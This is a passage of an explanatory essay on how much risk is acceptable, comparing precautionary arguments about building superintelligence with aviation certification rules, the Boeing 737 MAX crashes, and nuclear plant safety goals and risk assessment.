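Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change, starts from a rule called maximin, which compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, maximin is absurdly timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and the alternative is worth 15 or 5. Maximin gives up the chance of 15 in order to avoid getting 5 rather than 6. Gardiner's "core" precautionary principle therefore applies maximin only under four conditions, which he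 adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody knows the likelihoods, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The requirement of realism rules out Manson's vengeful God. Gardiner's rule also compares options instead of eliminating them, so there is usually one left to choose. How it applies to superintelligence is less clear. The likelihoods are certainly insecure and extinction is unacceptable, but people who hope that AI will cure most diseases care a great deal about the gains. The answer also depends on the worst realistic outcome without superintelligence. If that is a nuclear war with survivors, maximin favours not building, since extinction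 is worse. But the worst cases are equally bad if the alternative is an engineered pandemic with no survivors, and maximin then gives no reason to prefer either option.

Daniel Steel builds the solution into the precautionary principle itself. His version has the form "if there is a threat of this harm, and we know this much about it, take this precaution", and the user specifies the harm, the knowledge required and the precaution, subject to two constraints. The principle must not rule out its own precaution (consistency), and among the precautions that pass this test, the user should choose the least burdensome (efficiency). Suppose the harm is extinction, the required knowledge is "it might happen for all we know", and the precaution is a ban on superintelligence. The ban might also lead to extinction for all we know, so this version fails the consistency test. The user must then require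 more evidence, such as a scientifically plausible mechanism, until the principle rules out superintelligence without also ruling out the ban.

Sunstein's charge does not apply to Steel's principle, because Steel allows only versions that do not forbid their own remedy. But the principle may not support the remedy its user had in mind. A ban still fails if there is a plausible mechanism by which enforcing it could end in nuclear war and the user counts that as the same kind of harm. If licensing and inspection would meet the same safety target at lower cost, efficiency favours them over a ban.

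Other philosophers restrict the principle to catastrophes. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, who co-wrote the 2004 criticism of the principle's vagueness as Lauren Hartzell, later proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Its eight conditions specify what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know before they act, and which precautions are appropriate. In an accompanying procedure, decision-makers estimate how likely harm is in different scenarios, list the available precautions and name who is responsible for taking them. Even Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear*, proposes a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, combined with close attention to costs and benefits.

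A narrow trigger helps when only one option poses a credible threat of catastrophe. For example, a rule against catastrophic technologies would not forbid a ban merely because the ban delays some medicines. But when both options pose a credible threat, somebody still has to judge which is greater, and a better definition of "catastrophe" won't settle that.

Stewart explores using precaution only when the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits fails to produce an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good outcome from AI is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and not building is worth 0. Building is then worthwhile on average if the chance of catastrophe is below about 1%, so the choice is settled when every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of that figure. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, both choices remain permissible, and a cautious rule such as maximin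 can then decide against building. This seems the most useful of the repairs for AI, where experts' estimates differ enormously, although it requires some agreement on which estimates are reasonable.

None of these repairs keeps the phrase "any chance above zero". Each replaces it with a threshold of evidence or a comparison between options.

### If extinction is infinitely bad

Treating extinction as an infinite loss amounts to demanding zero risk. Suppose a superintelligence has a probability p of causing extinction, with a loss L, and otherwise brings a benefit B. On average, building it is worth (1 − p)B − pL. If L is infinite, this is minus infinity for every p above zero, whether p is one in two or one in a trillion, and however large B is.

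But there is also some probability q of extinction if nobody builds advanced AI, so not building it has an expected value of minus infinity too. The calculation then favours neither option, and it ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction no better than a one-in-two chance. Treating extinction as infinitely bad therefore amounts to demanding zero risk, which leaves no way to choose when every option carries some.

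The simplest answer is that extinction is finitely bad. About eight billion people are alive, and even the future Hunt and Yampolskiy want to protect, which they say could last billions or trillions of years, contains a finite number of people. A loss that large can justify great effort to remove a small risk, but it does not make every possible risk decisive. People give disasters extra weight without treating them as infinite. In Sunstein's example, most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble loses only $19.80 on average.

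Someone who thinks that no ordinary benefit could ever outweigh extinction can avoid using infinite values by choosing the option with the lowest chance of extinction and considering other benefits only to break a tie. This is the least-risk rule again. It does give guidance, but it is fanatical. It would require a precaution that cost half the world's income every year and lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion trillion. Other benefits would almost never count, because exact ties almost never happen.

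Regulators often avoid this by ignoring risks whose probability falls below a "de minimis" threshold. Boyer-Kassem notes that without such a threshold, any far-fetched possibility could trigger precautions. But small risks add up. If the threshold were one in a million, and developers released 10,000 AI systems that each independently carried half that risk, every system would pass, yet the total risk would be about 1 in 200. The threshold therefore has to apply to the combined risk of the whole programme rather than to each system.

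Safety engineers mostly put the worst outcomes in a top class of severity and set a maximum frequency for that class, rather than multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by a value for its harm. This separates the judgement of how bad an outcome would be from the judgement of how likely it is. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues for the same separation, because almost any sacrifice looks tolerable once extinction enters the calculation. Its example is from 1942, when physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not.

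The physicists were right to calculate the risk rather than stop at the possibility of extinction. But they had a good theory of the reaction they feared, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. Without one, estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary widely, and arguments from possibility alone become tempting. Haller's *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk* uses reasoning parallel to Pascal's to argue that self-interest supports precaution even when people doubt the models that predict disaster. Manson's reply applies if a mere possibility is enough to justify precaution. It has much less force against a threat supported by evidence, because evidence, unlike mere possibility, can favour one side.

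### The demand as a veto

The best defence of demanding absolute safety is to read the demand as a rule against building a superintelligence unless it is shown to be safe. If nobody can ever show that, as Yampolskiy believes, the rule amounts to a ban. The rule is consistent because it applies only to the new technology, not to the world without it, so not building the technology is always allowed.

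A burden of proof can usually be met without absolute certainty, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that the proponent of a risky activity would have to prove with such certainty that it is safe. One advantage of putting the burden on the proponent is that it gives a company a reason to look for evidence of safety, whereas a company whose product is presumed safe may prefer not to know. If no evidence could lift a veto, the company would lose that reason to look.

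Defenders of the veto must also explain why not building should be the default. Hunt and Yampolskiy briefly answer that there is "no hurry to develop superintelligence" and conclude that pausing is wiser. Most of the dispute depends on whether there is in fact no hurry.

There are good reasons to wait before building superintelligence. Humans have lived without it for about 300,000 years. If nature had posed a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, the odds of lasting that long would have been about one in ten trillion, so the natural risk is presumably much lower, although we could only have observed a history in which humans survived. Waiting is also easier to undo, since a society that waits can build superintelligence later, but one that loses control of a superintelligence may never regain it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when one option is irreversible and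 people may learn more later, they should give the reversible option extra weight. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "quasi-option value".

This argument supports a pause better than a permanent ban. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody will ever be able to show that superintelligence is safe, we have less to learn by waiting, so keeping the choice open is less valuable. Waiting is also not wholly reversible, since people may die of diseases that AI would have cured. The 300,000-year record of human survival is weak evidence about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which are recent. And unless a ban covers every capable developer, somebody less careful may build superintelligence instead. Sunstein also warns that a default can seem safer than it is, because people feel losses relative to the status quo more keenly than equal gains they never received, and tend to think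 of nature as benign.

Not building superintelligence also carries some risk, so it fails the zero-risk test too. Its defenders have to argue that it is less dangerous than building, using the same uncertain, probabilistic evidence that they refuse to accept from developers. If they succeed, a rule of choosing the least risky option already forbids building, and the demand for certainty adds nothing. If the evidence shows that building is less dangerous, demanding certainty makes a catastrophe more likely. The demand is most useful when nobody can tell which option is more dangerous, because somebody still has to choose a default, and it is sensible to choose one that people can reverse.

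### "Safe" as a standard and zero as a goal

Part of the disagreement is about the word "safe". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and his colleagues Niklas Möller and Martin Peterson distinguish an absolute concept of safety, in which a safe thing cannot cause harm, from a relative one, in which its risk is tolerably low. An airline that calls its flights safe is using the relative concept, and passengers understand that planes sometimes crash. Safety engineers also use the relative concept. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case is an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context.

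Hansson and his colleagues also argue that safety depends on how much people know, as well as on the estimated risk. Suppose two bridges each have an estimated one-in-a-million chance of collapse this year, but one is built from steel that engineers have used for a century and the other from a new alloy that they tested for a month. Most people would call the steel bridge safer, because the estimate for the alloy bridge might be badly wrong. Much of the unease about AI seems to come from this kind of uncertainty. Someone who rejects a developer's estimate of a one-in-a-million risk may be willing to accept a risk of that size but want better evidence for the estimate.

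Absolute safety is still useful as a goal. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the aim that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. Sweden has not reached it and may never do so, but the goal changed how engineers design roads. They now assume that drivers will make mistakes and try to make those mistakes less likely to kill, with steel cables between opposing lanes, roundabouts instead of crossroads, and low speed limits where cars mix with pedestrians. Road deaths fell from more than 500 a year in the late 1990s to somewhat over 200 in recent years. Vision Zero does not explain the whole decline, since cars also became safer and deaths fell in other rich countries.

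Critics have called it irrational to pursue an unreachable goal. Hansson and his colleagues reply that such a goal can be rational if people can get closer to it and it motivates them to try. Sweden never made zero deaths a condition of driving, so the objection that demanding zero risk would stop all activity does not apply to Vision Zero. Vision Zero also sets no number of deaths at which engineers may stop improving safety, which makes it more demanding than a risk threshold.

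An AI developer could adopt the same goal and keep reducing the chance of catastrophe after meeting a regulator's limit. This would not settle whether a government should allow superintelligence at all, a question Sweden had settled for cars long before 1997. Swedish engineers also learned where to put barriers by studying thousands of crashes, but nobody can learn to prevent human extinction from repeated cases of it.

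## How did aviation arrive at one in a billion?

Aircraft designers learn from crashes, as Swedish road engineers do, but they must also meet numerical limits before a new airliner carries passengers. The best known limit requires each failure that could destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. It comes from rule 25.1309, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publish in closely matching versions. The rule applies to an aircraft's systems, such as hydraulics, electrical power and flight controls, and not to the strength of its wings.

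### Where the number came from

The guidance to the American rule, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the figure to the British regulators who certified Concorde, starting in the 1960s. The guidance to the European rule, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, gives the same reasoning in three steps:

1. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
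2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. New designs should do no worse.
3. Suppose an aircraft has a hundred "failure conditions" that could be catastrophic, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. If each gets an equal share of the total, its limit is one in a billion per flight hour.

The International Federation of Airworthiness points out that a hundred years is about 876,000 hours, so the historical accident rate is roughly one accident every hundred years of continuous flight. A billion hours is about 114,000 years.

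At first the Concorde standard limited only the combined probability of all catastrophic failures. Checking a design against that limit required analysing every system and adding up the results, which proved impractical. Giving each failure condition a fixed share of that limit let brake engineers, for example, check their own design without waiting for everyone else. EASA says the regulators chose the number of conditions "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had a thousand such conditions, each exactly at its limit, its systems would cause one serious accident per million hours, ten times the target.

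The figure therefore comes from two rough estimates and an arbitrary count. Its only value judgement is that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than old ones. Nobody asked how many deaths passengers would accept in return for cheap travel. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed with it, alongside other engineering rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. That is a good reason to keep using it for aircraft, but it doesn't make one in a billion a general measure of acceptable risk that can simply be applied to AI.

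### The severity scale

Less serious failures have looser limits. Engineers go through everything the aircraft's systems do, ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and put the result in one of five classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | The passengers' films stop playing | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 1 in 1,000 |
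| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limits are approximate because data on how often parts fail are imprecise. For the two worst classes, the FAA can accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit.

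Designers rely on backups to meet the strictest limit. Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of its two hydraulic systems, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during an hour's flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10 billion. But if the pipes of both systems run past the same wheel, one burst tyre could cut them all, and the calculation would no longer hold. Engineers therefore also have to look for common causes of failure, including fire, leaking fluids and mistakes by mechanics.

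Regulators do not rely on calculated probabilities alone. They also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and with rare exceptions designers must assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. Where nobody can calculate a meaningful probability, as with cabin evacuation equipment, the agency exempts the equipment from the numerical rule and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

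### The 2024 rewrite

The FAA rewrote rule 25.1309 in 2024 but kept the one-in-a-billion figure. As FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains, the main change concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. For example, a backup pump could be dead for weeks, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster while its pilots believe they have a spare. The old rules allowed the FAA to certify such a design.

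Where two failures could together cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, a manufacturer must now show that adding further protection is impractical and that the chance of the hidden failure already being present is at most 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the chance of the catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. These two limits multiply to 1 in 100 million per flight hour, so the designer has to do better on at least one of them to reach one in a billion. For example, if the working pump fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that the backup has already failed must be below 1 in 10,000.

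The new text also applies the same criteria to more of the aircraft's systems, so that fewer hazards are left uncovered between the separate rules for engines, flight controls and other equipment. It requires the inspections that the safety analysis depends on. The ban on catastrophic single failures is now in the rule, although a version was already a design objective in the FAA's older guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*. EASA had adopted similar changes in 2020.

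### What the number covers

One in a billion is the limit on the hourly probability of a single failure condition in one type of aircraft, averaged over all the hours that type will fly. It is not the chance that a flight crashes, which also depends on pilots, weather, air traffic control and other factors. The FAA says the figures are not goals for the accident rate.

Multiplying the limit by the number of hours flown shows how different the two are. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted about 40.6 million flights in 2024. If the average flight lasted two hours, airlines flew about 81 million hours that year. A single failure condition exactly at its limit, present in every aircraft, would cause an accident about once every 12 years. A hundred such conditions would cause about eight a year.

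IATA recorded seven fatal accidents in 2024 from all causes, or about one per 12 million hours. If aircraft systems had caused as many accidents as the limit allows, they alone would have roughly matched that total. The comparison is rough, since one year is a small sample and a "serious" accident need not be fatal, but it suggests that most systems are much safer than the limit requires. At the historical rate of one serious accident per million hours, there would have been about 80.

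The limit is also less strict than its wording implies for an aircraft type that sells in large numbers. "Extremely improbable" officially means that nobody expects the failure to happen in the entire life of all aircraft of that type. But if 5,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in those 300 million hours.

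### Why software has no failure rate

Pumps wear out, and engineers can count how many fail in a million hours. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails because of mistakes in its specification or code, and it will fail every time it meets the circumstances that expose one. A second computer running the same program doesn't protect against these mistakes, because it will make the same error at the same moment.

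Engineers used to find design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. EASA explains that this may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all their possible states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Manufacturers also can't fly for billions of hours before certification to measure how often the software fails. Regulators therefore don't assign a probability to software failure. They instead require "development assurance", meaning evidence that the developers worked in a way likely to find and correct their mistakes.

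The usual standard for software is DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA in 2011. Its five levels correspond to the severity classes. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is level A and must meet 71 objectives. Levels B, C and D have 69, 62 and 26, and level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none. The objectives include tracing every piece of code to a written requirement. At the higher levels, people other than the developers must check more of the work.

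Testing also becomes more thorough. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the software deploys the brakes when the aircraft is on the ground and its wheels are turning. One pair of tests must differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, another pair must differ only in whether the wheels are turning, and the result must change within each pair.

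None of this produces a failure rate. Level A software is presumably safer than level C software, but nobody can say by how much, so engineers have no number to enter for it in a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident). The standard also mainly shows that the software meets its requirements. As with a mathematical proof, the software can pass and still be dangerous if those requirements are wrong.

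### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software that Boeing had added because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, and it used only one such sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS, working as designed, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

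Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The limit for that class is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and the ban on single failures does not apply, so the design could rely on one sensor. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, the ban would have ruled out the design, however reliable the sensor was. Lowering the limit for catastrophic failures from one in a billion to one in a trillion would have made no difference, because nobody had put this failure in that class.

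The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Both regulators consider it infeasible to estimate the probability of pilot error, so specialists judge whether the crew will notice the failure and can deal with it without too much work. If so, the analysis can treat the right response as certain. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and counteract it, using a procedure they already knew for a runaway stabiliser (the small wing at the tail).

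The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without simulating the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the controls, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The manuals did not tell the pilots that MCAS existed. A congressional investigation reported that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The day before the Lion Air crash, however, other pilots had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Pilots could therefore sometimes respond as Boeing had assumed, but Boeing was wrong to rely on them always doing so.

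Congress passed a law in 2020 in response to the crashes. The FAA's new guidance, which follows one of the law's instructions, emphasises that manufacturers should document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. Manufacturers should also consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all. But specialists still decide whether a response is reasonable to expect, so a similar misjudgement remains possible.

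### Certification, experience and investigation

A manufacturer must convince the regulator that an airliner is safe before it carries paying passengers, so missing evidence keeps the aircraft out of service. But certification cannot catch every wrong estimate. Boeing calculated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice within two weeks, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. The estimate was wrong by a factor of at least 200. Nobody died, regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box.

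Such corrections are possible because thousands of similar aircraft make similar flights every day, and most faults show up as incidents before they cause a disaster. But these incidents prevent disasters only if somebody acts on them. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened about three months after the estimate.

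International law requires countries to investigate serious accidents to prevent more of them rather than to assign blame. In the United States the NTSB does this. It does not regulate airlines or manufacturers, and it can criticise the FAA. The FAA says its 2024 rule responds to four of the board's recommendations. Two of them, made in 1999 after rudder failures on older 737s, took 25 years to reach the general rule. The FAA acted sooner on the 737s already in service, ordering a redesigned rudder control system in 2002.

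## How much risk may a nuclear power plant pose?

Nuclear engineers have much less operating experience than aircraft designers to check their safety estimates against. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of about 20,000 years, and in that time three major accidents have melted reactor cores. Nuclear regulators therefore rely more on calculated risks than aviation regulators do. They also begin by asking how much danger a plant may add to the lives of neighbours who never chose to use it.

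### The American safety goals

A 1954 law required American reactors to provide "adequate protection" to the public, but Congress never defined the phrase. For decades, regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection, without saying how much risk remained. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975.

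In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy. The NRC's answer, in 1986, was that a plant should add no significant risk to its neighbours' life and health, and that its risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. It gave two numerical objectives:

- **Early death.** For an average person within a mile of the site, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
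- **Cancer.** For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

When the NRC set these objectives, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer killed about 2 in 1,000. The limits are 0.1% of those rates, or 5 in 10 million a year for early death and 2 in a million a year for cancer death. Many people in the industry had argued for 1%. The NRC chose 0.1% because it expected people living near a plant that met the limits to have no special concern about it, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

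### From the goals to working targets

A pump designer cannot easily work out a neighbour's chance of dying of cancer, which depends on the wind, the evacuation and where people live. The NRC therefore uses two targets that depend more directly on the plant itself. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

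The release target follows from the early-death objective. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years and gives the average person within a mile a 1 in 20 chance of dying, that person's yearly risk is 5 in 10 million, which equals the objective's limit. The core-damage and release targets together imply that the containment building should prevent a large early release in at least nine out of ten core-damage accidents.

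The 1986 policy also suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff spent years trying to define a large release. They gave up in 1993 after finding that every definition would make the guideline hundreds or thousands of times stricter than the health objectives.

None of these figures is a legal limit. In 1990 the commissioners said the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. A plant that follows the NRC's detailed regulations counts as adequately safe, and the goals help the NRC decide whether those regulations are strict enough. A plant with a calculated core-damage frequency of 1 in 5,000 would not automatically lose its licence, but the NRC would expect its owner to propose only changes that did not increase the risk.

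Other countries use similar targets, but some are stricter, especially for new plants:

| Country | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large release, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000, early releases only |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Canada, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Finland, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |

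Japan, Canada and Finland define a large release by the amount of caesium-137, a radioactive substance that can make land unfit to live on for decades. Their threshold is roughly a hundredth of what escaped at Fukushima in 2011. The American objectives count only deaths. More than 150,000 people left their homes because of Fukushima, but radiation caused no early deaths among the public, so the accident would have counted as harmless under the early-death objective. In 2000, NRC staff considered a goal for limiting land contamination but rejected it because they could not predict contamination well enough. After Fukushima, the commissioners again declined to add one and told staff to update the cost-benefit guidance instead.

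### The British scheme

Britain has limits that a plant must not exceed, and it also requires operators to keep reducing the risk below them. The scheme grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Its chairman, Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, publish guidance on tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988, arguing that the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks. In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to other industries. It divides a person's yearly risk of death into three regions:

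| Region | Worker | Member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the existing precautions working |

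The limit for the public is lower because a worker gets a wage in return for the risk, while a neighbour may get nothing. HSE proposed a stricter public benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear plants.

Limits on each person's risk take no account of how many people might die together. A one-in-20,000 risk to each neighbour falls in the same region whether a plant has ten neighbours or ten thousand. HSE therefore added a criterion that the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this on an earlier judgement about the oil and gas installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. The criterion sets no stricter limit for an accident that could kill 5,000. Britain's nuclear regulator has a stricter target for accidents that kill 100 or more, with a limit of one in 100,000 a year and an objective of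 one in 10 million. The one-in-10-million figure also appears in debates about AI.

Below the intolerable region, ALARP mostly determines how much an operator must do to reduce risk. Suppose new equipment would halve the chance of an accident that kills 50 people, from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000. Over 40 years, it would save 0.1 lives on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £200,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the equipment at any higher price. If the regulator counted a cost as grossly disproportionate only above ten times the benefit, ALARP would require the operator to pay up to £2 million. HSE sets no single multiple, but according to its guidance in *COMAH Safety Reports*, the judgement should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

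The NRC's advisers proposed something similar in 1980. Each of their targets had an upper limit and a lower goal. Plants would have had to keep improving safety as long as doing so cost less than $1 million per cancer death averted or $5 million per early death averted. The 1986 policy has neither the upper limits nor the cost rule.

### How analysts calculate the risk

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate frequencies as low as one accident in 100,000 years, which are too low to measure by watching a reactor. The method breaks an accident into a chain of failures that are common enough to count.

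Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years. It then needs one of two diesel generators to run the cooling pumps. The fault tree for each generator adds up the probabilities of the possible causes of failure. If the starter fails 1% of the time, the fuel supply fails 0.5% of the time, and a mechanic has left the generator disconnected another 0.5% of the time, the generator fails about 2% of the time. If the two generators fail independently, both fail 0.02 × 0.02 of the time, or once in 2,500 attempts.

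An event tree then follows the accident forward. The numbers here are invented, and the table shows only the branch on which everything goes wrong:

| Event | Chance, given the events above it | Frequency of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| The grid connection fails | 1 in 20 a year | 1 in 20 a year |
| Both generators fail | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 50,000 a year |
| Nobody restores power before the batteries run out, and the core melts | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500,000 a year |
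| The containment fails early | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million a year |

A real assessment adds up thousands of such chains. It may then model the weather and the evacuation to estimate how many people would die.

As with an aircraft's hydraulic systems, the result depends heavily on shared causes of failure. If one in 20 generator failures comes from something that disables both machines, such as a bad delivery of fuel, the chance that both fail rises from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 700, and core damage becomes more than three times as likely. If a flood that disables the grid connection, both generators and the batteries comes once in 1,000 years, it alone causes core damage 500 times as often as the original chain. An analysis that omits the flood would therefore put the plant's risk far too low, even if every other number were right.

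### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Its executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites, which made the estimate seem much more certain than it was.

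In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but said the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty. The panel could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979.

The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light led the operators to think the valve was shut, and they cut back the emergency cooling. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so the study's estimate implied about a 1 in 40 chance of a meltdown over that period. The accident therefore cast doubt on the estimate, but it supported the study's finding that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than the huge pipe breaks that most concerned regulators.

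Later assessments of individual plants also varied for reasons that had little to do with safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a watchdog group, described two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, that had the same design and owner. Watts Bar's estimated likelihood of an accident was at first 13 times Sequoyah's, but the ratio fell to two after some recalculation. The group also pointed out that the backup shutdown system in one company's reactors had proved much less reliable in service than estimated.

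### Predicted and observed accidents

If every reactor had exactly met the American core-damage target, the world could have expected about two core-damage accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. When two are expected, the chance of three or more is about 32%, so the record is compatible with the target.

The accident record is harder to reconcile with the lower figures in many plants' own assessments. If the true rate were 1 in 50,000, the expected number of accidents would be 0.4, and the chance of three or more would be under 1%. Chernobyl is a poor test of those assessments, because it was a Soviet design that no Western analyst had assessed in this way. Without it, the chance of two or more accidents is about 6%, which is suspicious but far from conclusive. All these calculations also combine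 old and new reactors of many kinds.

The count is worse if it covers melted cores instead of accidents, because three cores melted at Fukushima. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then disabled nearly all the backups at once by flooding most of the generators, along with batteries and switchgear. One air-cooled generator in a separate building survived and kept two other reactors from melting. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but it put off building defences.

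The containment record is also poor. Four of the five melted cores released large amounts of radioactive material, while the containment at Three Mile Island largely held. Chernobyl had no containment building of the Western type. At Fukushima, the loss of power that melted the cores also left workers struggling to cool the containments and relieve the pressure inside them. An analyst who multiplied the chance of a meltdown by a separate one-in-ten chance of containment failure would have missed this shared cause.

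Chernobyl's operators had disabled safety systems for a test, and a design flaw made the reactor's power surge as its control rods went in. The NRC's advisers had the same kind of problem in mind in 1987 when they called for allowances for incomplete analysis. They noted that existing methods mostly covered a plant's design, not how well people ran it. One precaution is equipment that can help even when analysts have not predicted the cause of a failure. After Fukushima, American plants bought portable pumps and generators that workers can connect regardless of what disabled the permanent ones.

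### The 2025 executive order

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the revision should balance safety against nuclear energy's benefits to the economy and national security. Three months later, the NRC's history of its safety goals described the 1986 policy as unchanged. The most important proposal since then concerns everyday radiation.

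American operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the legal limits. The reasoning resembles that behind Britain's ALARP. ALARA draws on the linear no-threshold model, which treats cancer risk as proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, so that every reduction lowers the risk. Trump's order said that such models lack a "sound scientific basis".

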